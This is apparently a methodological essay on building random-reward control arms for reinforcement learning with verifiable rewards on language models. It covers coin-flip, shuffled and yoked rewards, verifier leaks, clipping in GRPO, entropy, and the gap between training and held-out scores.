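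The shuffle should be allowed to leave some rewards where they were, because forbidding this would make the rewards depend on correctness again. Suppose two of the eight rollouts are correct and earned a 1. If no rollout may keep its own reward, each correct rollout has to take its reward from the other seven, only one of which earned a 1, so its chance of getting a 1 is 1/7. A wrong rollout has two 1s among the other seven, so its chance is 2/7, twice that of a correct rollout.

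Within-group shuffling solves the update-count problem, at least at the start. An all-wrong group still has eight zeros after shuffling, so the control gets updates of the same size, and on the same kinds of problems, as the true-reward arm. However, the verifier still determines which problems produce an update. In the uneven batch above, all the updates would come from the six problems that the model sometimes solves. Half of the rewarded rollouts would be correct, compared with about 2.5% of the unrewarded ones, even though the rewards within each problem are random. Practice on problems of suitable difficulty could itself help a model, and this control would share that benefit.

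Shuffling across a batch breaks the link between rewards and particular problems. The experimenter pools the scores of all 512 rollouts and reassigns them at random, so only the total number of rewards depends on the verifier. In the uneven batch, the 24 or so rewards would spread over about 20 problems. This is similar to using a weighted coin, except that the total follows the control's own pass rate during training. Batch shuffling is more useful when the verifier gives graded scores, like the one in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that gave partial credit for near misses. Shuffling preserves the spread of such scores, which a coin that gives only 0 or 1 can't reproduce.

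Outside reinforcement learning, one comparison found little difference between similar controls. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, trained small models on a teacher model's choices between pairs of ordinary words, and the students improved at coding. One control drew choices at random at the teacher's overall rate. Another shuffled the teacher's choices across all prompts, and a stricter one also held fixed how often they disagreed with the original public model at each level of difficulty. The controls scored 45.1%, 46.2% and 45.9% on the coding test, against 51.2% with the true choices, though the first figure comes from a single run. But this was supervised training, where a uniform set of labels still produces updates, and there is more reason to expect the designs to differ under GRPO.

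### Copying rewards from a twin run

A yoked control receives the rewards that another run earned. The name comes from animal learning, where one animal can end a series of shocks by pressing a panel and its yoked partner gets the same shocks whatever it does. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applied the idea to pairs of identical language models playing a game in which each model chose A or B twice. One copy was much more likely to earn a reward for "B, then A" than for any other sequence. The other copy received the same rewards, play by play, regardless of its own choices. The study mainly tested how fast each copy later learned a new task, and the copies with control over their rewards learned faster.

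In an RLVR experiment, the experimenter would save the true-reward arm's rewards and give them to a second run with the same problems in the same order. The control then gets the same number of rewards at every step, including the increase as the first model improves, which a coin with a fixed weight can't reproduce. Both runs also have mixed groups, where some answers are rewarded and others aren't, on exactly the same problems. With a within-group shuffle, which problems have mixed groups depends on what the control itself can solve.

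The runs must use different sampling seeds. If they share a seed, identical models will produce the same rollouts at the first step, so the copied rewards will be correct. The rollouts may stay similar for some time after that. Even with different seeds, the copied rewards show which problems the other model could sometimes solve, so they carry the same information about difficulty as a within-group shuffle.

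Schulz's game also had a penalty of 0.2 for choosing B first, which depended on each copy's own choice. The yoked copies learned to avoid it. A control model could likewise learn from a length penalty or format bonus in a language-model experiment. Schulz removed the penalty in a second experiment and fixed both copies' answers in advance. In every set of eight plays, the control copy received exactly two rewards, placed without regard to its answers. In GRPO, giving two rewards in every group of eight produces advantages of 1.73 for the rewarded answers and −0.58 for the rest, without a verifier. This method suits an experimenter who wants constant advantages and doesn't need to match the number of updates.

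The table compares the designs at the start of training on two batches of 64 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. In the even batch, the model solves each problem 5% of the time. In the uneven batch, it solves six problems half the time and never solves the other 58.

| Reward | Problems with an update, even batch | Problems with an update, uneven batch | What the verifier still determines |
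|---|---|---|---|
| True | 22 | 6 | Which rollouts get rewards |
| Fair coin | 63 or 64 | 63 or 64 | Nothing |
| Coin matched to the run's 35% average | 62 | 62 | The coin's weight |
| Coin matched to the starting success rate | 22 | 20 | The coin's weight |
| Shuffle within each group | 22 | 6 | Which problems produce updates, and the size of the advantages |
| Shuffle across the batch | 22 | 20 | The number of rewards in each batch |
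| Copied from a twin run | 22 | 6 | Which problems produce updates at each step of the twin's training |

### Rewards that only look random

Researchers often group inverted, incorrect-label and format rewards with random ones because none of them rewards correctness. Mao and colleagues separate them by what each reward depends on. A reward for incorrect answers depends on the verifier, a format reward depends on the response, and an independent coin flip depends on neither.

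Inverting a reward of 0 or 1 only changes the sign of every advantage, so the inverted reward discourages exactly the rollouts that the true reward encourages. The inverted reward keeps all the information, because swapping 0 and 1 recovers the true reward. If a model gets worse under inverted rewards, this shows only that the algorithm responds to them.

Incorrect-label rewards still favor some responses over others. Shao and colleagues also needed the answer key to find problems where the base model's most common answer was wrong, so the key influenced both the rewards and the choice of problems.

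A format reward ignores whether the answer is correct, but it still teaches the model to present its answers properly, which can raise accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Training on exact answers raised accuracy to 44.4%, from a baseline of 18.3% with three worked examples in the prompt. With a reward for format alone, 97% of responses had the right format, and accuracy reached 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other, which is 30% and 16% of the gain from exact answers. If an experimenter used the format reward as the random arm, those gains would look like evidence that the algorithm improves the model even when the reward carries no information. A format arm works better alongside a coin-flip arm, because it shows how much a model can gain just by presenting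 its answers properly.

### What the independence theorem requires

Mao and colleagues' theorem gives a precise test of whether a control is free of the verifier. It has two parts. The first is the result described earlier, that independent coin flips with a fixed probability carry no information about correctness. If X_t is the problem at step t, R_t the reward, C_t the correctness of the response according to the verifier, and H_t the training history up to that point, then

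$$I(R_t; C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between reward and correctness, which is zero when knowing one doesn't help to predict the other.

The other part concerns the whole run. Suppose the starting model, the training procedure and the joint distribution of all the random draws stay the same, and no training decision depends on the verifier. Then replacing the verifier with any other doesn't change the distribution of training trajectories, where a trajectory is the full sequence of states the model passes through. Individual runs will still differ by chance, but each possible run has the same probability with a perfect verifier, a broken one or one that marks every right answer wrong.

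The reason, as noted earlier, is that no step uses the verifier's output. A single function can describe one step of the control:

$$H_{t+1} = F(H_t, X_t, U_t, \Xi_t)$$

Here H_t includes the model's parameters and the optimizer and sampler states, U_t is the random draws used in sampling, and Ξ_t is the coin flips. The verifier isn't an input, so changing it can't alter any step of the run.

A badly designed control can satisfy the first part but not the second. For example, if the experimenter flips a fair coin to set each rollout's reward but uses the verifier to choose the problems, each reward carries no information about correctness. The run still depends on the verifier, because a different verifier would have chosen different problems.

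The condition on the joint distribution can also fail when the rewards and the problem order each look random on their own. Suppose an experimenter prepares a list of fair coin flips and a random order of problems, then rearranges the flips so that heads fall on easy problems. The flips are still half heads and the problems are still in random order, but the pairing between them now depends on the verifier.

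A fair coin passes this test. A weighted coin also passes if the experimenter fixes its weight before the run, even though the weight came from the verifier. Both shuffles fail because, with a verifier that rejects everything, they would produce no rewards and the model would never change. A yoked control also fails, because a different verifier would have given the twin different rewards to pass on. Experimenters can still use the designs that fail to answer useful questions, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

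The theorem rules out correctness feedback from the verifier, but training without such feedback can still push a model in a consistent direction. The theorem also doesn't cover decisions made before the run. Mao and colleagues note that an experimenter may have used labelled tests to choose the starting checkpoint or the training procedure.

An experimenter can check that the code satisfies the theorem by running the control for a few steps, then repeating it from the same seeds with a dummy verifier that returns zero for every response. Both runs should have the same problems, coin flips and rollouts. Some GPU calculations aren't exactly repeatable, so small numerical differences may eventually change a rollout, but a different choice of problems in the first few steps would point to a leak from the verifier. The coin should have its own random-number generator, because a verifier that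 draws random test cases from a shared one would change the later flips.

### How the verifier gets back in

Most leaks come from parts of the training code that people don't usually think of as the reward. Filtering is the most common risk. *Checking the Checkers* describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all responses have the same reward. In a coin arm, this is harmless if the filter uses the coin flips, since it then discards only 0.8% of groups of eight. If the filter uses the logged correctness instead, it discards 66% of groups at a 5% pass rate, and the model trains only on problems that it sometimes solves.

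Some systems replace the discarded groups until the batch is full. This gives both arms the same number of mixed groups, which removes the update-count problem, but the true-reward arm then has to sample about three times as many problems. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) turned replacement off in its control arm, which used a simple pass-or-fail reward, to show that training stalls when groups are uniform. That was sensible for its question, but it meant that the arms differed in both reward and replacement. In a random-reward experiment, it is better to have replacement on in both arms or off in both.

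Experimenters also filter problems before training, for example by removing those that the base model always or never solves. If both arms use the filtered set, the comparison is fair and the theorem applies to the training that follows, but the result applies only to problems selected this way. Filtering again during the run, using the current model's pass rate, violates the theorem's condition.

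A curriculum can leak information from the verifier in the same way. Suppose training moves to harder problems once the model passes 70% of the current ones. If logged correctness triggers that move in the random-reward arm, the verifier controls which problems the model trains on. Copying the timing of the moves from the true-reward arm doesn't solve this, because the verifier determined that timing too. A schedule set in advance by step number avoids the problem in both arms.

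Information from the verifier can also reach the control arm through the number of rollouts per problem. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) points out that a fixed budget of eight rollouts can produce no correct answer to a hard question while wasting rollouts on an easy one. A system that moves rollouts towards hard questions needs a way to identify them. If it uses the verifier's scores, the control arm needs a fixed allocation instead.

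Early stopping and checkpoint selection can use the verifier at the end of a random-reward run. Correctness may rise and fall during the run, so an experimenter who stops it at its highest logged correctness, or keeps the checkpoint with the best true score, will report a gain even if the average change is zero. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits of information about the verifier, which is three bits for a choice among eight runs.

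Choosing the best of eight runs provides at most three bits of information, but it can still raise the score substantially. Even one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one. Suppose random rewards don't change accuracy on average, but final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of eight will on average be about 7 points above the mean. Tuning the random-reward arm's learning rate by its true score has the same effect.

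Parts of the reward that don't depend on the verifier may also affect accuracy. For example, a length penalty in the random-reward arm favors shorter responses, which may be more accurate or more likely to finish before the length limit. The experimenter can remove such terms from both arms or keep them in both. If they stay, the experiment tests only the correctness reward, and the control arm's reward is no longer purely random.

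### A default, and when to depart from it

The best default is a fair coin, flipped separately for each rollout when its reward is due. Everything else should match the true-reward arm, including any length or format terms, and the number of steps should be fixed beforehand. The verifier should run only to log correctness. Problem filters and curricula should be off or follow rules that never use the verifier's scores. This design meets the theorem's conditions without using even the verifier's pass rate, and its results are easy to compare with published ones.

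After the run, the experimenter should check the correlation between the coin flips and the logged correctness. With 64 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and 300 steps, there are 153,600 pairs. If the flips are independent of correctness, the correlation would usually be within about 0.005 of zero. A correlation of 0.02 would almost certainly mean a bug.

Whether to use a different coin depends on the share of mixed groups in each arm. If the true-reward arm has 90% and the coin arm 99%, a fair coin is good enough. If the true-reward arm has only 34%, a second control with a coin matched to the starting success rate is worth another run. The fair coin gives the algorithm more opportunities to change the model, which makes both a rise and damage easier to produce. A fall under the fair coin therefore doesn't rule out a rise under a coin that produces fewer mixed groups.

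Within-group shuffling is the better choice when the experimenter suspects that the verifier helps mainly by steering training towards problems of the right difficulty. It should be run alongside the fair coin, because without the coin arm, a rise in the shuffled arm could come from either the choice of problems or the algorithm. Batch shuffling suits graded scores. A yoked run is worth the extra work when the true-reward arm's pass rate changes too much for any fixed coin to match. A lottery suits experiments where only one part of a larger reward is in doubt.

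## Checking whether the training algorithm moves the model without information

Setting rewards by independent coin flips keeps the verifier's information out of a training run, but the model can still change. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points with such rewards, so something other than the reward must have moved it towards better answers. The training algorithm is the obvious candidate. In its simplest form, it should leave the model unchanged on average when rewards are random, but the versions people use add several refinements, and researchers disagree about whether one of them, clipping, produced the gain. An experimenter can test clipping's effect in a particular set-up by repeating the random-reward arm without it.

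### Why the average update is zero

For one problem with G rollouts, the raw update before any clipping is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i S_i$$

Here A_i is the advantage of rollout i, and S_i is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make that rollout more likely. With random rewards, the advantages depend only on the coin flips, and each one averages zero whatever the rollouts contain. Averaging over the flips therefore gives

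$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g \mid \text{rollouts}] = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathbb{E}[A_i]\, S_i = 0$$

When the reward is a fair coin flip, the updates cancel on average because each possible update has an equally likely opposite. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 give advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, while the equally likely rewards of 0, 1, 1, 1 give the same numbers with the signs reversed.

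Shao and colleagues point out that when rewards are random, most of a good model's penalized answers are correct, so the fact that most of its rewarded answers are also correct does not explain the gain. If 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, a fair coin rewards six of those 12 on average and leaves the other six unrewarded.

Most training code passes the raw update through an optimizer, often a version of Adam, which rescales each parameter's update according to that parameter's recent history. At the first step of a fair-coin run, the mirror-image argument still works because reversing the raw update also reverses the rescaled one. A weighted coin doesn't produce mirror-image pairs, so its rescaled updates may not average to zero even though the raw ones do. After the first step, the optimizer also carries over momentum from earlier updates, and Mao and colleagues caution that the zero-mean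 result then no longer applies automatically.

The result also applies to an average over many possible sets of coin flips. A single update nearly always moves the model, and hundreds can take it far from its starting point. One random-reward run that rises is therefore compatible with an algorithm that has no preferred direction, but if most runs rise, something is pushing the model.

### How clipping can favour likely tokens

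In the main experiment by Shao and colleagues, each step produced 1,024 rollouts, which the algorithm split into eight batches of 128, with one update for each. At the first of the eight updates, the model is still the one that wrote the rollouts, so clipping has no effect and the average update is zero. By the second, the parameters have moved, and the tokens in the remaining rollouts have slightly different probabilities. The ratio ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. For each token, GRPO maximizes

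$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε at 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

If the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability improves this objective until the ratio reaches 1.2. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective until the ratio reaches 0.8. In each case, the objective is flat beyond that limit, so the token contributes nothing to the update. The table shows what each case adds to the update and what remains after averaging over the coin flips.

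| Ratio ρ | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | A∇ρ | 0 | +μ∇ρ |
| From 0.8 to 1.2 | A∇ρ | A∇ρ | 0 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | A∇ρ | −μ∇ρ |

Here, ∇ρ is the direction that raises the token's probability, and μ is half the average size of an advantage. With rewards set by a fair coin and 16 rollouts, Chen and colleagues report an average size of 0.967, so μ is about 0.48.

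Within the clipping limits, positive and negative advantages cancel, as they do without clipping. Outside them, clipping blocks updates in one direction, so a token that has become more than 20% more likely is only pushed down, and one that has become more than 20% less likely is only pushed up. The calculation assumes that a token's own advantage hasn't already affected its ratio. This is reasonable if the algorithm uses each rollout once, but not if it makes several passes over the same rollouts.

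Clipping tends to pull tokens back towards their earlier probabilities, but it holds down likely tokens less than unlikely ones because a probability can't exceed 1. Shao and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. With ε at 0.2, its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping never pushes it down. The same is true of every token with a probability above about 0.83. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, after a rise of less than half a percentage point. Shao and colleagues suggest that this is how training with random rewards concentrates a model on what it already tends to do, such as writing Python for Qwen2.5-Math.

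Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and a single parameter controls the choice. If chance raises the unlikely token to 0.20, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is 1.33, and clipping pushes it back down. If chance lowers it to 0.10, the ratio is 0.67, and clipping pushes it back up. The likely token's ratio stays within the clipping limits in both cases. The strength of the push is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the unlikely token's new probability. This product is 0.16 after the rise and 0.09 after the fall, so clipping resists a rise in the unlikely token more than a fall.

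### What happened when clipping was off

Shao and colleagues tested this account by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards without clipping, in three ways. First, they deleted the clipping rule from the code and still made eight updates per step. Second, they combined all 1,024 rollouts into one update, so that the model being updated was always the same version that had generated the rollouts. Third, they cut the number of problems per step from 64 to eight, which gave 128 rollouts and again only one update.

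Over 650 steps, the runs without clipping reproduced neither the gain of about 21 points nor the increase in code. The average probability the model assigned its own tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it, as the account predicts.

When the group repeated the experiment with several seeds, the runs without the clipping rule varied enormously. They showed no meaningful improvement on average, but some reached high scores, so clipping can't be necessary for a large gain. The group suggests that the noisy updates may have reinforced useful behaviors by accident.

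The runs with one update per step were much steadier, but they had much less training. After 650 steps they had made 650 updates, which the standard run completes in about 81 steps. The repeats with different seeds lasted about 200 steps, which is as many updates as the standard run makes in 25. The flat curves could mean that clipping causes the gain, or that the runs stopped before a gain could appear.

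### Four algorithms with the same random rewards

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this by changing the whole algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of competition problems with four algorithms, using both true and random rewards. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, are designed to follow the true policy gradient, which is the direction that increases expected reward. The other two, PPO and GRPO, modify this gradient with clipping and other adjustments that make training more stable or efficient.

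RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

RLOO neither divides by the standard deviation nor clips. For rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, it gives advantages of 2/3, −2/3, 2/3 and −2/3, where GRPO would give 1, −1, 1 and −1. REBEL fits the model to pairs of responses to the same problem, so that the change in their relative log-probability, divided by a step-size setting, matches the difference between their rewards. When the rewards are random, that difference averages zero, so the best fit with enough data is no change.

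As the theory predicts, performance with RLOO and REBEL stayed flat with random rewards and rose with true ones. The rise rules out the possibility that it stayed flat because these methods couldn't train the model. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably with random rewards, but not always for the better. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

Oertell and colleagues used a toy problem without language, a two-armed bandit with equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option the policy was already more likely to choose, while REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which RLOO builds, did not. There was no pretraining data to leak and no reasoning to bring out, so the preference must have come from the algorithm.

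The group blames the adjustments in PPO and GRPO, including clipping and normalization. For random rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't give the raw update a direction, because it uses only the rewards and changes the size of the advantages while leaving their average at zero. Clipping is the more plausible cause of the bandit result. The language-model result is harder to interpret, because a rise with one seed and a fall with another could be noise around no change.

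### The case against clipping

Chen and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with nearly the same settings and reached the opposite conclusion. Across several independent runs, scores sometimes declined with clipping and often improved without it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training, and about 0.1% on average.

They also derived a bound on the effect of clipping. With their settings, the unclipped part of the objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

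That comparison is less decisive than it looks because it considers only size, not direction. With random rewards, the large unclipped part points in a different direction at each update and mostly cancels out, while a small correction that always points the same way adds up. After n updates, random pushes have typically moved the model by about √n times their size, while a consistent push has moved it by n times its size. A consistent push one-seventeenth as large would catch up after about 17², or roughly 290, updates. A run of 300 steps with eight updates each has 2,400 updates. Clipping corrections surely don't all point the same way, so this calculation exaggerates their effect, but the bound alone doesn't rule them out. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence against them.

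The two experiments may also have measured different gains. In the later one, Chen and colleagues used a prompt that tells the model to box its answer, and their model scored about 64% on MATH-500 before training. Shao and colleagues' model started at 49.4%. Both models ended near 70%, although one group trained with clipping and the other without it. Before training began, Chen and colleagues' model therefore already had much of the gain that clipping was supposed to explain. Clipping might help a model recover from a poor prompt but do nothing more.

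### Entropy and wrongly rewarded answers

Chen and colleagues think that clipping mainly affects the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over different responses. A model that gives two responses probabilities of 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69, which falls to 0.42 if the probabilities shift to 0.85 and 0.15. In their random-reward runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and could rise without it.

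Lower entropy can raise a score computed from sampled responses, but it didn't do so reliably in these experiments. The Qwen model improved in runs where its entropy rose. When the group trained it on harder problems from past AIME exams, its score fluctuated with little improvement, and in one clipped run its entropy fell while it settled on a poor solution. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved steadily early in training on the same problems. The group thinks that concentrating a model's probability helps when most of that probability already lies on correct responses, and can hurt performance when it doesn't.

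Clipping keeps training stable. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, but at around step 150 its updates became enormous and its score collapsed. The reported effect would therefore have depended on when the experimenter stopped training, with a gain of 11 points at step 100 and severe damage much later.

To explain which models benefit, Chen and colleagues count the mistakes that a coin makes. It can reward a wrong answer or fail to reward a right one. Suppose n_c of the G rollouts are correct. True rewards would give the correct rollouts a combined reward, measured from the group's mean, of n_c(G − n_c)/G. Random rewards give them zero on average, so the expected loss is

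$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

The loss is 4 when eight of 16 rollouts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. It also varies less between groups in the second case. The paper argues that strong models therefore suffer less from random rewards and have smoother training curves.

The formula gives the same loss of 1.75 when only two rollouts are correct, so the size of the loss alone can't separate strong models from weak ones. But with 14 correct rollouts, a fair coin on average rewards one wrong answer and overlooks seven right ones, whereas with two correct, it rewards seven wrong answers and overlooks one right one. The group proves that once more than half the rollouts are correct, the share of the loss from cases where wrongly rewarded answers outnumber overlooked ones shrinks as accuracy rises.

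This helps explain why training with random rewards might not harm a strong model. It doesn't explain why the model should improve, because the loss is measured relative to training with true rewards. The average push towards correct answers is still zero at every level of accuracy.

The average results over six runs fit the claim about model strength reasonably well.

| Model | Clipping | Before training | After random rewards |
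|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | On | 48% | 49% ± 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Off | 64% | 70% ± 1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | On | 66% | 74% ± 3 |

The comparison covers only three models, and they differ in more than strength. The Llama model was trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and Chen and colleagues note that both its base model and its teacher showed contamination on MATH-500. The Llama model's gain therefore doesn't show that a model can improve on this test without contamination, although the small Qwen model shows that a possibly contaminated model doesn't always improve.

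### Different models trained on the same rollouts

Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same responses and coin flips, which tests whether the number of wrongly rewarded answers can account for the gains. That number was identical within each pair of runs, yet the later checkpoint gained more on average on both sets of responses (4.5 points against 0.6, and 13.7 against 2.9).

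The experiment used 16 pairs of runs for each set of responses, with 500 updates per run. Both models started with identical LoRA weights, small sets of added parameters that training changes while the original model stays fixed. The best results differed even more than the means. On the earlier checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier one started at 2.5% and never finished above 9.5%.

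Something about the starting model must therefore affect how it responds to the same training. Mao and colleagues accept that this doesn't refute the theory of Chen and colleagues, which concerns models that train on their own fresh rollouts. A stronger model may benefit both from writing better responses and from learning more from the same set of responses.

The prompt also matters. In the same group's random-token experiment, large gains appeared only when the prompt kept the maths instruction. Training changed the model by a similar amount either way, with the average size of one set of added weights at 2.10 with the instruction and 2.30 without it. So the model still moved without the instruction, but not in a direction that helped with arithmetic.

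The same algorithm ran in both conditions, so clipping alone can't explain the difference between them. But the conditions were imperfectly matched. The fully random prompts excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "answer", while the random text in the other condition could include them. The successful runs also used the same instruction as the test, so their training was closer to the test format.

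Clipping hardly ever took effect in these experiments. The algorithm made one update for each group of four rollouts, so the ratios should have stayed at 1. Across most of the study, only 0.24% of steps had any token outside the clipping limits. An earlier set of 55 runs had no such steps out of 27,500, and Mao and colleagues report that gains still occurred. Together with the unclipped successes in the two Qwen experiments, these gains are good evidence that random rewards can raise scores without clipping.

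Another part of the update could also have moved the model in a consistent direction. The random-reward arm, unlike the true-reward arm, included a small extra term meant to compare the model with its starting version. As written, the comparison drops out of the calculation, and the term only lowers the probability of whatever the model has just sampled. This effect could average to zero if the model sampled from all possible tokens, but the experiment excluded the least likely ones, as is common, so the total update may not average to zero. The term never uses the verifier, so the independence theorem still holds.

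### How updates that average zero can change performance

Even without clipping or extra terms, an update that averages zero can change average performance. Let f be a smooth measure of the model's behaviour, such as the probability that it uses a particular method, and let θ be its parameters. Mao and colleagues expand the expected change after one random update with learning rate η:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\theta+\eta\hat g)-f(\theta)] = \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\text{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(\theta)\,C\big) + o(\eta^2)$$

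The usual leading term, which is proportional to η, disappears because the average update is zero. The main remaining term depends on the curvature of f, ∇²f, and on the covariance of the updates, C, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The trace, tr, sums the effect over all directions, and the last term is negligible when η is small.

Suppose a model uses a good method on 15% of problems, and a random update shifts the log-odds of using it by 0.5, up or down with equal chance. The share becomes 22.5% or 9.7%, which averages 16.1%. The shift averages zero, but the share rises on average because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steeper above 15% than below it. Starting from 85%, the same shifts would lower the average to 83.9%. The effect shrinks with the square of the shift, so a shift of 0.05 has about a hundredth of the effect, but many small effects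 can add up over a long run.

Chen and colleagues derive a term of the same kind for entropy. Without clipping, random rewards in a choice between two options lower the expected entropy when the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it when that probability is higher. A confident model therefore tends to become less confident, which fits the rising entropy in their unclipped runs.

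The expansion shows that average performance isn't guaranteed to stay flat, but it doesn't predict whether performance will rise or fall, because the curvature can have either sign. Benchmarks also often score only the response built by choosing the most likely token at each step. That score jumps when a different token becomes the most likely, so it isn't smooth. The amount of noise doesn't reliably predict the gains either. In theory, the raw updates vary about 1.8 times as much with four rollouts per group as with eight. In an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs by Mao and colleagues, 11.4% of runs showed gains with groups of four and 10.9% with groups of eight, though a later comparison found a sharper difference.

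### Repeating the random arm without clipping

If the random-reward arm rises, the experimenter should repeat it with an unclipped update whose average is zero, such as RLOO, and check whether it still rises. Removing only the clipping from GRPO is a narrower test, because the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

The number of updates must stay the same, or the new run may look flat only because it has had less training. The experimenter can change Shao and colleagues' settings from 300 steps, each with 64 problems and eight updates, to 2,400 steps, each with eight problems and one update. Both versions use 307,200 rollouts and make 2,400 updates, but in the new one every update uses fresh rollouts from the current model.

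Switching off the clipping rule in the code is still worthwhile, because Mao and colleagues found some ratios outside the limits even with one update per group. This probably happened because their software calculated the old and new probabilities in slightly different modes. The experimenter should also remove any term that compares the model with its starting version, and any bonus for entropy or length, because these can affect the direction of the update independently of the reward. A limit on the overall size of each update can stay. It shrinks large updates without changing their direction, so a fair coin's mirror-image pairs still cancel, and it may help prevent the kind of collapse that ended the Llama run.

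A true-reward run with the same unclipped update is also necessary. If it rises within the same number of steps, as the RLOO and REBEL runs did for Oertell and colleagues, the method can train the model and a flat random-reward run is informative. If the true-reward run is also flat, the learning rate may be too low. Both arms need several seeds because unclipped runs vary a lot.

| Random arm with clipping | Random arm without clipping | Most likely explanation |
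|---|---|---|
| Most runs rise | Flat | Clipping causes the rise |
| Most runs rise | Most runs rise | The rise doesn't need clipping, and the starting model and prompt are the next things to vary |
| Flat | Most runs rise | Clipping was holding back changes that happen to help this model |
| Some rise, some fall | Some rise, some fall | Accumulated noise, with no clear direction |

If the rise in the random arm disappears without clipping, the experimenter can use the unclipped update for the main comparison too, which makes a rise in the true-reward arm much harder to attribute to the algorithm. If the rise persists, changing the algorithm won't remove it, but the experimenter will learn more about its source by repeating the random arm with a different starting checkpoint or with the task instruction removed from the training prompts.

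## Keeping scores on training problems apart from held-out tests

Whether the curve for a random-reward arm rises depends on which score the experimenter plots. Training software usually plots the average reward, which stays flat when a fair coin sets the reward, whatever happens to the model. A flat line next to the true-reward arm's rising curve therefore doesn't show that the model improves only with a verifier, because the line would be just as flat if both models had improved equally.

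The reward curves of other controls mislead in different ways. Shuffling rewards within each group keeps their number the same, so the average reward equals the control's own accuracy and can rise. A yoked control gets the rewards of its twin in the true-reward arm, so its reward curve exactly matches that arm's, even if the control model has collapsed.

Logged correctness is the right training curve to compare across arms, but it covers only the problems the model is training on. The experimenter also needs held-out tests, because scores on training problems can rise for reasons that have little to do with general learning.

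### Why scores on training problems rise

The simplest reason to keep the two scores apart is that the model sees the training problems repeatedly. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification. The study used 618 training tasks and 265 held-out ones. A program earned 1 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. In 500 steps, the model went through the training tasks about 13 times.

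| Checkpoint | Training reward | Held-out reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 0.022 |
| Step 430, the best held-out score | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500, the end | 0.752 | 0.539 |

In the last 70 steps, the training reward rose by 0.157 while the held-out reward fell by 0.042. Tan reads this as a sign of overfitting. The two checkpoints alone are weak evidence, because each step used only 16 tasks, and an average over so few can easily be off by 0.1. The held-out score at step 430 was also the highest of about 100, so some decline afterwards was likely. But Tan reports that the held-out reward was also below the training reward on average, which is harder to explain by chance.

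Repetition can't affect scores on the first pass through the training pool, because the model writes its rollouts for each problem before it trains on them. A run of 300 steps with 64 problems per step uses 19,200 problems, so no problem needs to repeat if the pool is larger than that. In Tan's run, problems began repeating after about 39 steps. Even without repeats, the pool may contain near-copies of the same problem.

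Tan also warns that the reward curve measures how well the model satisfies the whole verifier pipeline, which is not necessarily its progress on the original tasks. This is partly because programs that compile but fail verification earn partial credit. The starting reward of 0.022 could have come from a model whose programs compiled 22% of the time and never passed verification. At the best checkpoint, a reward of 0.581 could mean that anywhere from 53% to 58% of programs passed, depending on how many of the others compiled. Logging the share that passed separately removes this ambiguity. Some specifications were also so weak that programs could pass without doing the intended task, and held-out tasks of the same kind have the same flaw.

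A score can also rise because more of the model's answers reach the verifier. Suppose a model gets 60% of its finished responses right, but the token limit cuts off 25% of its responses before they reach an answer. Its score is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. If training shortens its responses so that the limit cuts off only 5% of them, the score rises to 57%, even though the model still gets 60% of its finished responses right. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, had a similar problem when they trained Qwen models to write verified programs. At first the models reasoned at length before writing each program, which used up tokens that the program needed. Turning off this reasoning raised the share of programs that passed.

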